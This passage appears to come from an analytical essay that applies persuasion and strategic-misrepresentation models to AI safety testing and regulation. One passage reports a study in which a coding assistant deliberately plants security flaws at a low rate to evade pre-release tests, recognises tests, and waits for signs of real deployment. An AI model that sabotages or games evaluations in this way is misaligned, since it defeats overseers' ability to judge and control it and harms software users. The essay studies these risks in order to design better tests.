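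If credibility is two thirds, the leader's best choice is to commission a fully revealing report. An independent bank reports "good" only when the economy is good, while a leader who interferes always makes the bank report "good". The firm therefore sees "good" two thirds of the time, and the economy is good in three quarters of those cases, which is just enough for the firm to make a large investment.

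If credibility is slightly lower, even a fully revealing report can't make the firm 75% sure, so the leader can get at most a small investment. The firm would make that investment without any report, and an honest report of "bad" would lose it. The leader therefore commissions a report that contains no information. Average investment drops from 4/3 to 1, counting a large investment as 2 and a small one as 1.

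The drop occurs when the 1/t limit on a pass's likelihood ratio falls below the ratio the reader needs. The same drop can happen with a safety test. Suppose a regulator starts from a 20% chance that a system is dangerous and approves systems only if the risk is below 5%. A company commissions a test that never errs unless the company interferes. If interference turns 21% of dangerous results into passes, a pass lowers the risk to just under 5%, and the regulator approves 842 of 1,000 systems. At 22%, a pass leaves the risk at 5.2%, and the regulator approves none. The company then has no reason to pay for an informative test.

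Lipnowski and colleagues prove that collapses of this kind occur, for some prior belief and some level of credibility, whenever the designer's interests conflict with the reader's. They rarely occur at full credibility, so a laboratory that everybody trusts can survive a small scandal, but one that is barely credible enough to influence readers may lose all its influence.

Between those extremes, some distrust can help the reader. When the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank's credibility is two thirds, the leader has to reveal more to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. This does not justify weakening a laboratory, because a regulator seldom knows how close the laboratory is to the point of collapse.

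### Calibration data that nobody can alter

The firm in that example knows how credible the bank is and which method the bank announced. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a reader who doesn't know the sender's method. With a known probability, the sender follows a fixed policy. Otherwise it says what it likes, and the reader can't tell which has happened. Before relying on any advice, the reader sees a sample of the sender's recommendations alongside the true outcomes.

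In one of Zhang and Li's simulations, a good source recommends the right action 85% of the time and a poor one 35% of the time. If a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely, seeing eight right recommendations out of ten raises the odds that the source is good to about 64 to 1. But a poor source with only four right could produce the same record by altering four entries.

Zhang and Li assume that "[t]he sender cannot choose or alter calibration messages, states, or records." A trusted certifier guarantees that the records are authentic and that the same source will supply the later advice. They write that if the sender could influence the sample, its incentives while the data were being produced would have to be modeled separately.

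To learn the tampering probability from experience, the regulator also needs some records that the company couldn't alter, though she doesn't have to protect every record. In Zhang and Li's model, the sender makes no choices while the sample is being collected, but a real company could behave well in any cases it expected her to check. She would therefore have to pick the cases at random after the company had submitted its results, as with re-runs.

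### How well the models fit AI testing

The optimal test depends on the cost of faking, and overestimating that cost even slightly can ruin the test. Suppose the regulator thinks faking costs 0.5 per unit of distance when it really costs 0.4. A company with a system at −0.2 would have a 40% chance of approval if honest, but it can fake a score of 1 and keep 0.52 after costs. Faking is also worthwhile for every other system below the top score, so all 200 noncompliant systems pass. If the real cost is 0.6, noncompliant companies stay honest and only 50 of their systems pass, as planned, but compliant companies also stop faking, so about 200 of their systems fail. A cautious regulator should therefore assume that faking costs less than her best estimate.

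It is also doubtful that bigger lies are always harder to tell, as Perez-Richet and Skreta assume. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026), which studies applicants competing for limited resources, makes the same assumption. It may hold for retraining a model to look safer, but changing 39 solved tasks to four in a log takes no more effort than changing seven to four. The difficulty may also vary between companies in ways that the regulator can't see. *Score-based mechanisms* allows for private differences in skill at gaming or discomfort with lying, and shows that the best rule may then have to use what applicants report about themselves as well as their scores.

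A large company may weigh gains and losses roughly as the models assume, but an AI system that interferes with its own test may not. If it cheats because of habits acquired in training, changing the odds of approval won't deter it. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out what a system that does weigh them would do. In their example, a coding assistant aims to plant security flaws in real software. It faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks, and a single flaw found in testing will prevent its release. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, its best plan is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real use.

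If the assistant can always recognise a test, it passes every time and the tests are worthless. If it is likely to eventually see unmistakable signs of real use, it may wait for them, and adding more tests won't catch it. Kovařík and colleagues warn against mistaking results about a simple model for results about reality. Their own example supports the warning, because a small change in what the system can notice reverses the conclusion.

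Perez-Richet and Skreta's tester is honest and works entirely in the regulator's interest. A laboratory that depends on its clients' fees could favour a client by claiming that its system, which scored −0.2, had won the lottery. Drawing the lottery from a public randomness beacon would prevent this. The laboratory must also keep the scores from the regulator. If she saw that a system recommended for approval had scored −0.2, she would want to refuse it, and companies that expected her to refuse would fake. This conflicts with the usual advice to let regulators inspect the full record. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Canetti and colleagues describe might show her that the lottery was fair without revealing the score.

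Knowingly approving some noncompliant systems would be the hardest part for a safety regulator to accept. A car slightly over the emissions limit does slightly too much harm, and the benefit of approving good cars can outweigh it. But a system that helps someone make a pathogen could do far more harm than any approved product does good. Suppose the regulator counts the harm from each noncompliant system in the example as 100 times greater, and faking costs stay the same. The average value of a system is then far below zero, and the optimal test approves only two of the 200 noncompliant systems. It also rejects 320 of the 800 compliant ones at random.

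She could exclude all noncompliant systems by giving the top score only a 50% chance of approval. Reaching that score would cost even a system just below zero slightly more than 0.5, so no noncompliant system would gain by faking. But the lottery would also reject 400 compliant systems, and a company whose safe model was rejected would have good reason to sue. Partial approval, such as a licence limited to a few supervised customers, would be easier to defend than a lottery, although a single customer could be enough to cause a disaster. Doubling the cost of faking would make both the lottery and the random rejections unnecessary.
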